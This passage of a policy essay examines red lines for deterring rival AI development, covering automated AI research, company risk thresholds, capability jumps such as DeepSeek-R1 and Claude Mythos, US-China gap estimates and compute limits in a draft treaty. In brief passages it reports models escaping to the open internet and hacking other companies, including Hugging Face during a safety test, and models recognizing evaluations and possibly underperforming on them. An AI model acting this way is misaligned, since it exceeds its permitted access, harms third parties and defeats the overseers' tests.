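MIRI objects that waiting for a recursion means reacting as late as possible. An AI's capabilities can go from permitted to forbidden quickly. AI that writes software on its own is an ordinary product, but it might soon produce a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. The recursion might also run too fast for outsiders to identify it and respond.

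Salami slicing is easy as well, because a rival can always say that it has merely bought better tools.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. Hendrycks has also argued that outsiders could detect a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing research. He and Khoja say that if the line did prove too close to superintelligence, the inspections that MAIM encourages would help states commit to earlier lines with wider margins.

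But "months to years" covers very different situations. If a recursion takes two years to produce superintelligence, a government that loses three months to detection and debate still has 21 months to act. If it takes four months, the government has only one month. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the whole transition takes a single year. The point about size is stronger, because thousands of AI systems working around the clock occupy a great deal of hardware, though the same hardware could be answering customers' questions.

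Full automation could also be too early a red line. IFP points out that it might only keep AI on its present trend. Laboratories could run short of useful data, or their models might improve at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but not at messier ones. Each advance may also be harder to find than the last, so that laboratories need ever more research to maintain the pace. In that case, a state that sabotaged a rival's laboratory as soon as its research was automated would be attacking a company no more dangerous than it had been a year earlier.

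MIRI's and IFP's objections imply different remedies. The red line should be much earlier if recursive self-improvement would be explosive, and should not exist if it would be ordinary. The surest way to find out is to allow the process to run, which the line is meant to prevent.

### What AI researchers think of the line

The best evidence of how people in the field see this question is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026). They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at a frontier AI company, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. They found participants through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations, and sought out people who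 disagreed.

The sample is small and not random. One author, working alone, devised the categories for the answers, and an AI model, Claude, sorted participants into them for the charts. The study is therefore a better guide to the reasons people give than to how many hold each view.

Twenty of the 25 participants counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs whole cycles of research. Researchers at frontier companies mostly thought this path was clear, while academics more often expected serious obstacles. Fifteen distinguished carrying out an experiment from coming up with the idea for it, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

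The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from AI developers or governments. This definition is much broader than a threat of foreign sabotage, and participants mostly discussed regulation. They disagreed about whether red lines are a good idea, and even supporters saw practical problems.

Field and colleagues call the main difficulty the specification problem. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit raised the same problem, warning that a concrete line becomes detached from the danger. The worry is "autonomous self-improvement", but nobody knows how to measure it, and taken literally the term might include a program that makes other programs run faster. A score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, is easy to measure, but a company could reach the score without doing anything dangerous, or do something dangerous without taking the test.

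Others doubted that anyone could enforce a line. One researcher at a frontier company called verification "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require an unjustifiable amount of surveillance. A former frontier-company researcher said that a line could be set so early that it handicapped useful work, or too late to be of any use. A current frontier-company researcher thought automated research might arrive and turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

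Another former frontier-company researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That is close to an argument for them, since two governments that distrust each other may do better with a crude rule both can understand than with a subtle judgment only one accepts.

Skeptics of red lines often preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research and more openness about models they use only internally. Such reports would help China's government judge whether an American company had crossed a line only if companies had to publish them, rather than send them only to Washington.

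The interviewers also had an optional question about a treaty barring AI systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously. The question drew on a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The statement would allow self-improvement only with "explicit human approval", which an inattentive engineer could also give.

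One participant, a professor at a Chinese university, said that readers on the social network Weibo think an intelligence explosion is years away and that Chinese AI companies mostly want to make money from applications. This is one person's impression from 2025. If officials in Beijing share this outlook, they may be slow to notice recursive self-improvement in the United States, and American officials should be cautious about assuming that a Chinese company is attempting it.

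### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy on severe risks that includes a threshold for automated AI research. A company that crosses its own threshold is supposed to add safeguards. The companies didn't write these thresholds with foreign sabotage in mind, but a government looking for a ready-made definition would probably start with them.

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set its threshold for automated AI research at the point where AI could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic clarified this in version 3.1 because readers could take it to mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to finish, doubling their productivity in the other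 half speeds up their work overall by only a third. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursue the relevant goals in a public roadmap of safety work.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines two levels of capability. AI reaches the High level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical level is full automation, which OpenAI would recognize either by a superhuman "research-scientist" agent or by the development of a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even for a model it does not plan to release. OpenAI (2026) published a further framework in May to meet new laws and said that the older one remains the foundation.

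*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from the same month, criticizes OpenAI for never explaining what would make a research scientist superhuman or which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. It also notes that outside organizations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also had two levels for research in its 2025 versions. At the lower level, AI has sped up progress substantially beyond its historical rate. At the higher level, AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions that September, and in April 2026 it added new "tracked" levels in some areas. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement but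 finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

The table compares these thresholds with the MAIM paper's example. For each, it gives the progress a project would make during a three-month delay, measured at the old pace, and the share of research AI would have to do to reach that speed in the illustration above, with s = 100.

| Source | What counts as crossing | Progress in three months | Share of research done by AI |
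|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two years of progress in one | 6 months | 51% |
| OpenAI, Critical | A new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | 15 months | 81% |
| Google DeepMind, higher level | AI can replace any team of the company's AI researchers at similar cost | No figure | No figure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Fully autonomous research; tenfold speed in their example | 30 months | 91% |

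Companies that all talk about automating AI research would therefore warn of it at very different times. OpenAI's speed test also involves a delay, because the faster pace must last "several months". If that means three months, the company would have made as much progress as 15 months would bring at the 2024 pace before the test was met.

A foreign government could not easily rely on a company to announce that it had crossed its threshold, because the company decides that for itself and would have a strong reason to interpret its own rules narrowly if an announcement could bring sabotage. IFP notes that the American government and the companies have not agreed on any guidelines for a sudden acceleration caused by automated research. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, write guidelines that include thresholds. IFP also argues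 that people who disagree about whether automation will bring a dangerous acceleration may still be able to agree on what to do if it does, and this argument applies between governments as well.

### How far automation has gone

Companies have handed much of their programming to AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code from 2021 to 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of the company's coding agent, and that each person produces eight times as much code.

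Researchers can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. If writing code took a fifth of a researcher's time and AI now does 80% of the coding 100 times faster, the formula above implies that research as a whole speeds up by about 19%.

There is also evidence that AI can do more than write code. IFP describes an Anthropic experiment in which the company's models had to propose and test hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. Over five to seven days they achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers. Anthropic's models also now clearly beat people in a long-running test of how much they can speed up the training of an AI model in a fixed time. Both tasks have a measurable result, but choosing which problem should get a laboratory's chips for the next six months is much harder to score.

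Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that their companies will fully automate AI research by 2028. In a simple model from METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, AI automates more than 99% of research tasks in 2032. If the last few percent matter as much as the formula suggests, the difference between automating 95% and 99% of tasks could matter more than the four years between these dates.

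The effect on overall progress is disputed. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models have set a new, steeper trend, but the research group Epoch AI, which runs independent tests, had found no recent speedup as of August 2026.

Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality and faster release of the Gemini 4 models. He said this in an interview that the Financial Times published on November 29, after Google had released four of the models between October 13 and November 18. But the term covered AI that helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, and Kavukcuoglu said that people would keep overseeing the process.

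By the MAIM paper's definition, Kavukcuoglu was describing AI-assisted research, not a recursion. But an official in Beijing who read only the headline would have learned that DeepMind's AI was helping to build itself.

### What a foreign intelligence service could see

A foreign analyst can learn a good deal without spying, because American companies talk openly about automating AI research and the idea is attracting money and people. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a startup she had co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, and that a company called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. This is good evidence of ambition but poor evidence of success, since companies that depend on investors have an incentive to exaggerate, as some of the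 more skeptical researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed noted.

Analysts can also test any model that is on sale. One popular measure is the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured in hours of human work. IFP says this length doubles about every seven months, while a frontier-company researcher in the interview study put the recent doubling time at four months. The researcher wanted to watch for 40-hour tasks, which were then perhaps five doublings away, or 20 months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower one.

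The most important models may never go on sale. Of the 20 participants who addressed the question clearly, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only four expected a public release. Selling such a model would help competitors and take up chips that could be used for research. One participant estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit saw heavy internal use of very advanced systems as a sign of a fast takeoff. If that is right, one of the best warning signs would appear just as outsiders lost the ability to test the models.

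The most revealing facts mostly exist only in company records. IFP lists what outsiders would need to know, including how often people review or correct the AI's work, how much computing power goes to experiments AI designed, how many research staff the company still employs, and how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones.

Even the American government can't count on getting information about automated AI research. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but IFP says neither state's law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to report a recent incident in which a model it was using internally reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

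A foreign service would therefore have to steal the information. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be easy at most AI companies, where staff messages and phones would reveal a lot. IFP recommends that the United States do the same to China, using a joint team from the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI. The team would watch Chinese laboratory executives, research leaders, computer systems and regulators, and would warn senior officials when Chinese AI development posed an imminent risk.

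Such a team could probably find out whether people still chose a laboratory's experiments. It would have more trouble learning how much faster the research was going, since the companies themselves struggle to measure that. A stolen message in which an engineer marvels that the AI "did everything" could refer to recursive self-improvement or to a single afternoon's work that went well.

The message might also have been planted. In the same recommendation, IFP urges the agencies to help American companies "track and mislead" industrial spies. This is sensible protection against theft, but it would make a red line around automated research harder to apply, because a Chinese analyst with a stolen memo would have to consider whether it was written to mislead China. A company's released models are harder to fake, and everyone can see a sudden jump in what they can do.

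## Sudden capability jumps: DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Mythos

A government could pay less attention to how a rival's laboratories work and more to what their models can do. But "a sudden jump" can mean that AI starts improving faster, that the leading country pulls further ahead of its rival, or that a model gains a specific dangerous ability, whether or not the pace has changed.

The MAIM paper supports the last two readings. Hendrycks and colleagues write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", although they don't say how large. They want governments to watch AI's abilities in sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology, as well as automated research.

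### Faster than the trend

Researchers have already found one break in the trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many benchmarks into a single index and finds that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch says the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR's measure, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, also sped up, but by 40% and from October 2024. Because the two measures differ on the size and date of the acceleration, a government that threatened to act "if progress accelerates" would have to specify which measure it meant.

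Analysts would also struggle to recognize a break in the trend while it was happening. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months or about eight index points behind the best closed ones in 2026, which implies a pace of roughly two points a month. Epoch gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is almost seven points wide, or more than three months of progress. If the pace doubled, the best model would be only four points above the old trend after two months. Results from several companies would help, but a government might still need a few months to be sure.

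When the whole field accelerates, it is also unclear who is responsible. Several companies in both countries adopted reasoning models within months of one another, so a state that wanted to punish the 2024 acceleration would have had to punish its own laboratories too.

### DeepSeek-R1

The biggest surprise of that period came on January 20, 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by a hedge fund, released a reasoning model called R1. It scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had kept its training method secret, but DeepSeek published a paper explaining its own. It also released R1's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone could run or modify it.

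Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. Nvidia alone lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors suddenly doubted that AI companies would keep needing so many of its chips.

The doubt rested on a claim that DeepSeek had built R1 for less than $6 million. That figure came from the company's report on V3, the earlier model from which it made R1. The final training of V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in the same report that this excluded its earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1, whose cost DeepSeek later put at $294,000. The research was the much larger omission, since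 a company can train a model cheaply once it has found the right method.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote later that month that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older at a much lower cost, and that costs had already been falling at about that rate. He was a competitor arguing for export controls on chips, but later tests mostly supported his assessment.

Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise at DeepSeek's success, which suggested that the intelligence agencies had not warned them, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication quoted in an AI Frontiers essay. The essay blames the surprise on a habit of watching chips and datacenters, since DeepSeek credited much of its success to better algorithms.

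Yet most of the evidence was public. DeepSeek had shown a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024 and published the cost of V3 in December, a month before the stock market fell. An analyst could have anticipated R1 by reading DeepSeek's technical report, but few people considered the company important. The CIA made a similar mistake about China's nuclear test site in 1964.

R1 was therefore a missed warning, since Washington should have known that a Chinese company was only about four months behind the first public version of o1. Many people then wrongly concluded that the American lead had vanished and that computing power no longer mattered much. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models later in 2025, they lagged American ones in performance, cost and security. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that R1 matched the best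 American system only briefly, in February 2025, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index. On Epoch's index R1 never did, and every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

If the United States had treated such a jump as a red line, it would have been preparing to sabotage a company for nearly matching an American product. Sabotage would also have come too late, because people around the world had copies of R1 by the time officials were alarmed, and destroying DeepSeek's servers would not have removed those copies.

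### Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

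In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Claude Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, it found a flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. Mythos found nearly all of the flaws it discovered, and wrote many of the attacks, without human guidance.

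Anthropic gave the model to a group that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks, its first for a model it wasn't selling. It later admitted more partners, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. In October it opened its strongest models, including the newer Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who pass a check.

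In its April announcement, Anthropic said developers had already repaired the three flaws it described. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. This is normal good practice. But Chinese servers also run Linux, and an official in Beijing could read the announcement as an American company saying it held a long list of unrepaired flaws in the world's software. The company also said that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with the American government, and that the United States and its allies had to keep "a decisive lead" in AI.

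In public, neither Washington nor Beijing treated Mythos as grounds for sabotage. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both countries were voicing concern about AI while still racing to build stronger models. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the lowest on record. Chinese leaders may have been more worried in private, but a government that tells its public it is catching up will find it awkward to announce that it must attack because it is falling behind.

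### Was Mythos a dangerous enough ability?

If "highly sophisticated cyberattack" is a red line, Mythos Preview is the first obvious candidate for having crossed it. The MAIM paper does not define the phrase. The paper's most alarming example is a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy all of a state's critical infrastructure, and nothing Anthropic reported comes close to that.

Government evaluators test AI models on *The Last Ones*, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The best American models complete an average of 28.5 steps, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This is a remarkable score, but the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately included a way in. Nobody has defined a point between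 this exercise and a national blackout at which a state would be entitled to act.

The ability also spread quickly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. K3 was clearly weaker. It reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, and it never ran its own code on the target in 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser, while the best models did so in 20. Still, it finished the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models already on sale had also done so, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. If China had drawn its red line at completing such an attack, one of its own companies would have crossed it by the summer.

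K3 also shows how little time a line based on publication would allow. The main concern in the MAIM paper, for virology and for cyberattack by criminals, is that outsiders will get hold of a capable model. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, and users can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, which nobody can recall. The line would therefore fall at the release of the weights, which Moonshot planned for July 27 at the latest. The British and American institutes published their assessment on July 23, so their governments would have had at most four days to read it and act against a private company that had announced its plans openly.

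Even for a closed model such as Mythos, a red line based on demonstrated ability is triggered late. Sabotage of a training run works best before the run ends, but the model can only be tested afterwards. By then it is a file that its owner can copy, and a rival can no longer prevent it from existing. The rival could still attack the datacenters where the model runs. It could also steal the weights to restore the balance, which the MAIM paper counts among the milder steps on its escalation ladder.

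### What tests miss

The American government is better placed than the Chinese government to compare the two countries' models. Chinese companies publish more of the actual product, although American companies may leak more secrets. Because DeepSeek V4's weights are public, CAISI could run the model itself on cloud servers, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. For the K3 comparison, British and American testers also had versions of the leading American models with the safeguards switched off, so that the models would refuse less and show their full ability. A tester in Beijing would have had only the public versions, which refuse many of the most informative requests, and could not have bought access to Mythos Preview.

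The most capable models may also be in use long before outsiders hear of them. Anthropic had been using Mythos to search for flaws for weeks before it chose to announce the model, and foreign governments learned of it only then. One commenter in an online discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, estimated that China was less than two months behind when comparing released models, but about six months behind when including Mythos, which Anthropic reportedly had by February.

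A model's abilities can also grow after a test, because users can keep improving a released model. A model that was permitted in May could cross a red line by August even if its developer did nothing.

Some models also seem to recognize when they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so the finding doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 hides its skills. But a model that can recognize a test could in principle deliberately do worse on it. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, which examines how AI systems may become harder to audit before release and to investigate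 after something goes wrong.

AI testers are falling behind. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers say they get far less time with new models than before. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face on their own during a safety test. An event like that is better evidence of a model's hacking skill than most benchmarks, and a rival that relied on public scores would not have found that evidence in them.

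K3 had no full success in 41 tasks, but with a sample that small, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 7%. An attacker who can run the model thousands of times doesn't need a high rate.

All of these problems make a model look weaker than it is. Developers can also make a model look stronger by choosing tests it does well on or by training it on problems like those in the tests. A capability red line would therefore produce missed warnings about secretive companies and false alarms about boastful ones.

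### How far behind is China?

DeepSeek V4 was released in April 2026, and its apparent lag behind American models depends on the benchmarks used. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks, two of them private, and found it comparable to GPT-5, which was released eight months before V4.

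V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 differed little on well-known public tests. On one mathematics competition, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. The gap was larger on a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, where V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On hard hacking problems, V4 scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

CAISI combines such results with a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

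p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The method finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, so solving a hard task is stronger evidence of ability than solving an easy one. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are at least 12 times as high. If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

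This explains how newspapers can report a 3% gap while CAISI reports an eight-month one. Two models that both score above 90% can't differ by much in percentage points, however different they are on harder work, so easy tests can make the gap look closed. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 similarly argues that Kimi K3's benchmark results are misleading when they put it level with American models only one to seven weeks older.

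Recent estimates of how many months Chinese models are behind also vary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports DeepSeek's own figure, which is less flattering than the company's benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the highest recent figure and points to export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the output of a stronger one.

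| Source | Comparison | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek, in CFR | V4 and the best released models, April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | V4 and the best released American models, May 2026 | About 8 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier | 4 months |
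| Ahmed | Chinese models and their competitors, November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

CAISI's estimate deserves the most weight for the spring of 2026 because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and kept some of them private. However, CAISI is an American government body with an interest in the result, and it could only compare released models. Its estimate of eight months is probably about right for those models but too low for the ones laboratories use internally.

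Another weakness of using a widening gap as a red line is that the leader can cross it without changing its behavior. If export controls slowed Chinese companies while American ones carried on as before, the gap would grow, and the Americans could comply only by slowing down or helping their rival. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the abilities China builds with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. A restricted release such as that of Mythos cuts off part of what China gets from the United States, so it could widen the gap while hiding its size.

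### When a few months matter

Wildeford and Delaney described 2022 to 2025 as a period without sudden jumps, in which China stayed about six months behind. Nobody threatened military strikes over that gap. The case for taking a similar gap seriously now depends on the pace of progress.

The length of the tasks that AI can complete gives a rough way to calculate this. If that length doubles every *d* months and the follower reaches each level *L* months after the leader, the leader's models can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the follower's can. METR estimated in 2025 that *d* was about seven months, and scaling01 puts it at about four for software. The shorter doubling times in the table are hypothetical.

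| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a 4-month gap | Leader's advantage with a 9-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4.8 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 23 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 512 times |

At today's pace, the leader's models can do somewhat longer tasks than its rival's, which is a commercial advantage and perhaps a military one, but hardly domination. If the doubling time for task length fell to a month, the same lead in months would separate systems with vastly different capabilities.

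Uncertainty grows in the same way. With a doubling time of seven months, it makes little difference whether the true lag is four months or nine, but if the doubling time is one month, the gap is 32 times as large at nine months as at four. So estimates that are good enough for today's policy would be nearly useless in the circumstances for which strategists want a red line.

The calculation assumes that the follower stays the same number of months behind, but the gap could grow or shrink. CFR suggests that it may already be growing, because American companies use AI to speed up their own development. American companies also have far more computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. But a follower can narrow the gap by learning from the leader's results or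 stealing its models. Longer tasks also don't translate directly into military power, so a model that can work unaided for a year is not necessarily 12 times as dangerous as one that can work for a month.

If the advocates are right about acceleration, a state should worry about a gap of several months only once progress has sped up. Figures from Epoch's index suggest that outsiders would need about three months to be sure that it had. If the length of tasks AI can handle were doubling every month, it would grow eightfold in that time. A government that wanted an earlier warning would have to look at a model's inputs before anyone can test the model. Computing power is the easiest of these inputs to see from outside.

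## Large training runs and concentrations of compute

Two years before the MAIM paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed using force against data centers to stop AI development. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, believes that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in Time in March 2023, he asked governments to shut down every large cluster of GPUs, the chips that train most AI models. Governments would also track all GPUs sold and cap the computing power that anyone, including militaries, could use to train a model. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

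When critics accused him of calling for violence, Yudkowsky replied that he meant conventional weapons and had been blunt on purpose. Otherwise, he argued, a nuclear-armed country might build the cluster, believing its threats would deter an attack that other governments felt they had to make.

His red line would apply to an ally's datacenter as much as to an enemy's, since he expects a superintelligence to kill its builders too. No one would have to determine what a datacenter is for in order to apply it.

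Abecassis's essay for MIRI recommends red lines around chip factories or large datacenters. Abecassis wanted deterrence to prevent advanced AI development altogether. He argued for focusing on hardware because outsiders can monitor it and a saboteur has a better chance of denying a rival hardware than other inputs.

Chip factories are easier to watch than datacenters. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today. But a red line would have to cover datacenters, because a line around factories would not affect the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that already exist, and a government could hardly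 threaten the main factories without threatening Taiwan.

### A treaty with numbers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, and the most detailed version of a hardware line. It would limit both the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model and the number of chips in one place, measured in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, and analysts use it as a common unit for chips of different makes.

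| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping chips together or networked | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

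Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They counted between 50 and 100 models that had already passed that limit by mid-2025. DeepSeek-R1, whose low cost alarmed Washington, took about four times that much compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and because they wanted a margin in case training methods improved. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below existing levels, requiring the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

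A numerical threshold also prevents some disputes. Two governments could disagree about whether a laboratory had "fully automated" its research, but not about whether 3 × 10^24 is more than 10^24.

Intent was the hardest question in the disputes over Iraq and Iran. Under the draft treaty, the parties would assume that anyone who trained a model above the limits without authorization was trying to build superintelligence. They would assume this of a company that went over the limit to make a better translation tool, unless the treaty's technical body had granted it an exemption.

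Under Article XII, a member state with "credible evidence" of a violation could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to announce what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression.

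This would give an attacker a treaty to cite, which American officials lacked against China in 1964. The legal case would be much weaker against a country that never signed, though Article XII also covers non-signatories.

The enforcement rules have a gap in the most important case, when the suspected violator is the United States or China. Inspecting a suspicious site requires both countries' agreement, so either could block an inspection of itself. Article XII does not require their joint approval before sabotage, so the accuser could then sabotage the site without an inspection. A government that had just broken the ban might also break its promise not to retaliate.

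Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign their proposed agreement now. They intend it as an end point, to be reached through confidence-building steps such as hotlines and notices of large training runs.

Governments already use FLOP thresholds for milder purposes. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who train models above 10^26 (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). A US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 to the federal government. A training run at California's threshold would use 100 times the compute MIRI's limit allows.

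Laws on large training runs work because the developer counts the compute it uses and faces a fine for lying, but a foreign government has to work out the amount itself.

### Hours to train, years to build

The arithmetic is simple. If a cluster has N chips, each chip can do r FLOP per second, and the cluster achieves a share u of that speed in practice, then a training run of C FLOP takes

time = C / (N × r × u)

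A cluster of 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 30% of that speed, would do 3 × 10^19 FLOP per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take about nine hours, one of 10^26 about 39 days, and one of 10^27 about a year.

The table applies the same assumptions to other clusters. The third and fifth rows use size estimates for two real datacenters, Huawei's in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The times assume that the whole site works on a single model, which is rare.

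| H100-equivalents | 10^24 (MIRI's ban) | 10^25 (EU) | 10^26 (California) | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.6 years | 66 years | 660 years | 6,600 years |
| 10,000 | 4 days | 39 days | 1.1 years | 11 years |
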